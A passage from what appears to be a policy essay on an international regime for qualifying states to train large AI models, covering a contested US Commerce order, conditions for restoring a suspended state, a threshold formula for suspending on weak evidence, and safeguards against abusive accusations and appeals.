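The order's legal basis was much weaker than its effect. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown notes that the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's replies as a release of its underlying technology. A customer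 with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. If an international body suspended a state on such uncertain authority, the state would probably ignore it.

### Getting the status back

To requalify, a suspended state should have to take different steps depending on why it lost the status. After a refused inspection, it would let the inspectors in and account for the time they were shut out. After an incident, it would explain the cause, fix it and let an outside team try to reproduce the incident. After a secret run, it would have to hand over the records, give inspectors access to the staff, and say where every copy of the model had gone. Nobody could fully verify its account of the copies, which is a reason to require a long period of closer monitoring before another large run.

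A weakened regulator takes longest to repair. The government could reverse a budget cut in a week, but new inspectors would need training, and reviewers would want to see the regulator refuse a request. After a revocation, reviewers should repeat all three tests, not just the one the state failed, because fixing one fault would be little evidence that the state still passes the other two.

The judging body should write down the conditions for return on the day it suspends a state. This would make it harder for members to add demands later, or to drop the conditions when they want the state back for commercial reasons, as happened when the Kimberley Process reopened the whole of the Central African Republic. The state could return in the stages of the June order, with safety testing and small runs first, then larger runs under a temporary limit.

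The harder problem is evidence that is worrying but weak. Suppose that *p* is the chance that an accusation is true, *H* the harm if a guilty state continues training, and *D* the cost of stopping an innocent one. The judging body should suspend the state when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

If *H* is 20 times *D*, suspension is justified whenever *p* is above about 5%. This threshold is sensible for one accusation, but a rival could raise a 5% doubt at almost any time. Four accusations a year, each leading to a 30-day suspension, would stop the accused state's training for a third of the year.

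Several rules would make this abuse harder. A suspension based on an accusation could expire after 30 days unless members confirmed it and published their reasons. It should not expire while the accused state is refusing inspectors, or the state could wait out the 30 days. Each country could have a limited number of accusations a year, and lose some of the next year's allowance if inspectors found nothing. An accuser could also have to accept an equally thorough inspection at home, although this would deter honest states with secrets as well as dishonest ones.

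The accused state could appeal to the arbitrators who also rule on refusals. Its large training runs should stay stopped while they decide, because otherwise suspended states would appeal to gain time. The arbitrators could let it continue runs below a low limit so that its researchers and data centres were not completely idle.

The judging body would also have to apply each trigger to every qualified state. If American testers found that a Chinese model could help with cyberattacks, they would have to run the same tests on American models before any state lost its qualification. Anthropic argued in June that the standard behind the order would stop almost every new release if officials applied it to all developers. The company was already suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the June order, but with only a private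 letter that gave no reasons, the company's supporters had little basis for ruling it out.
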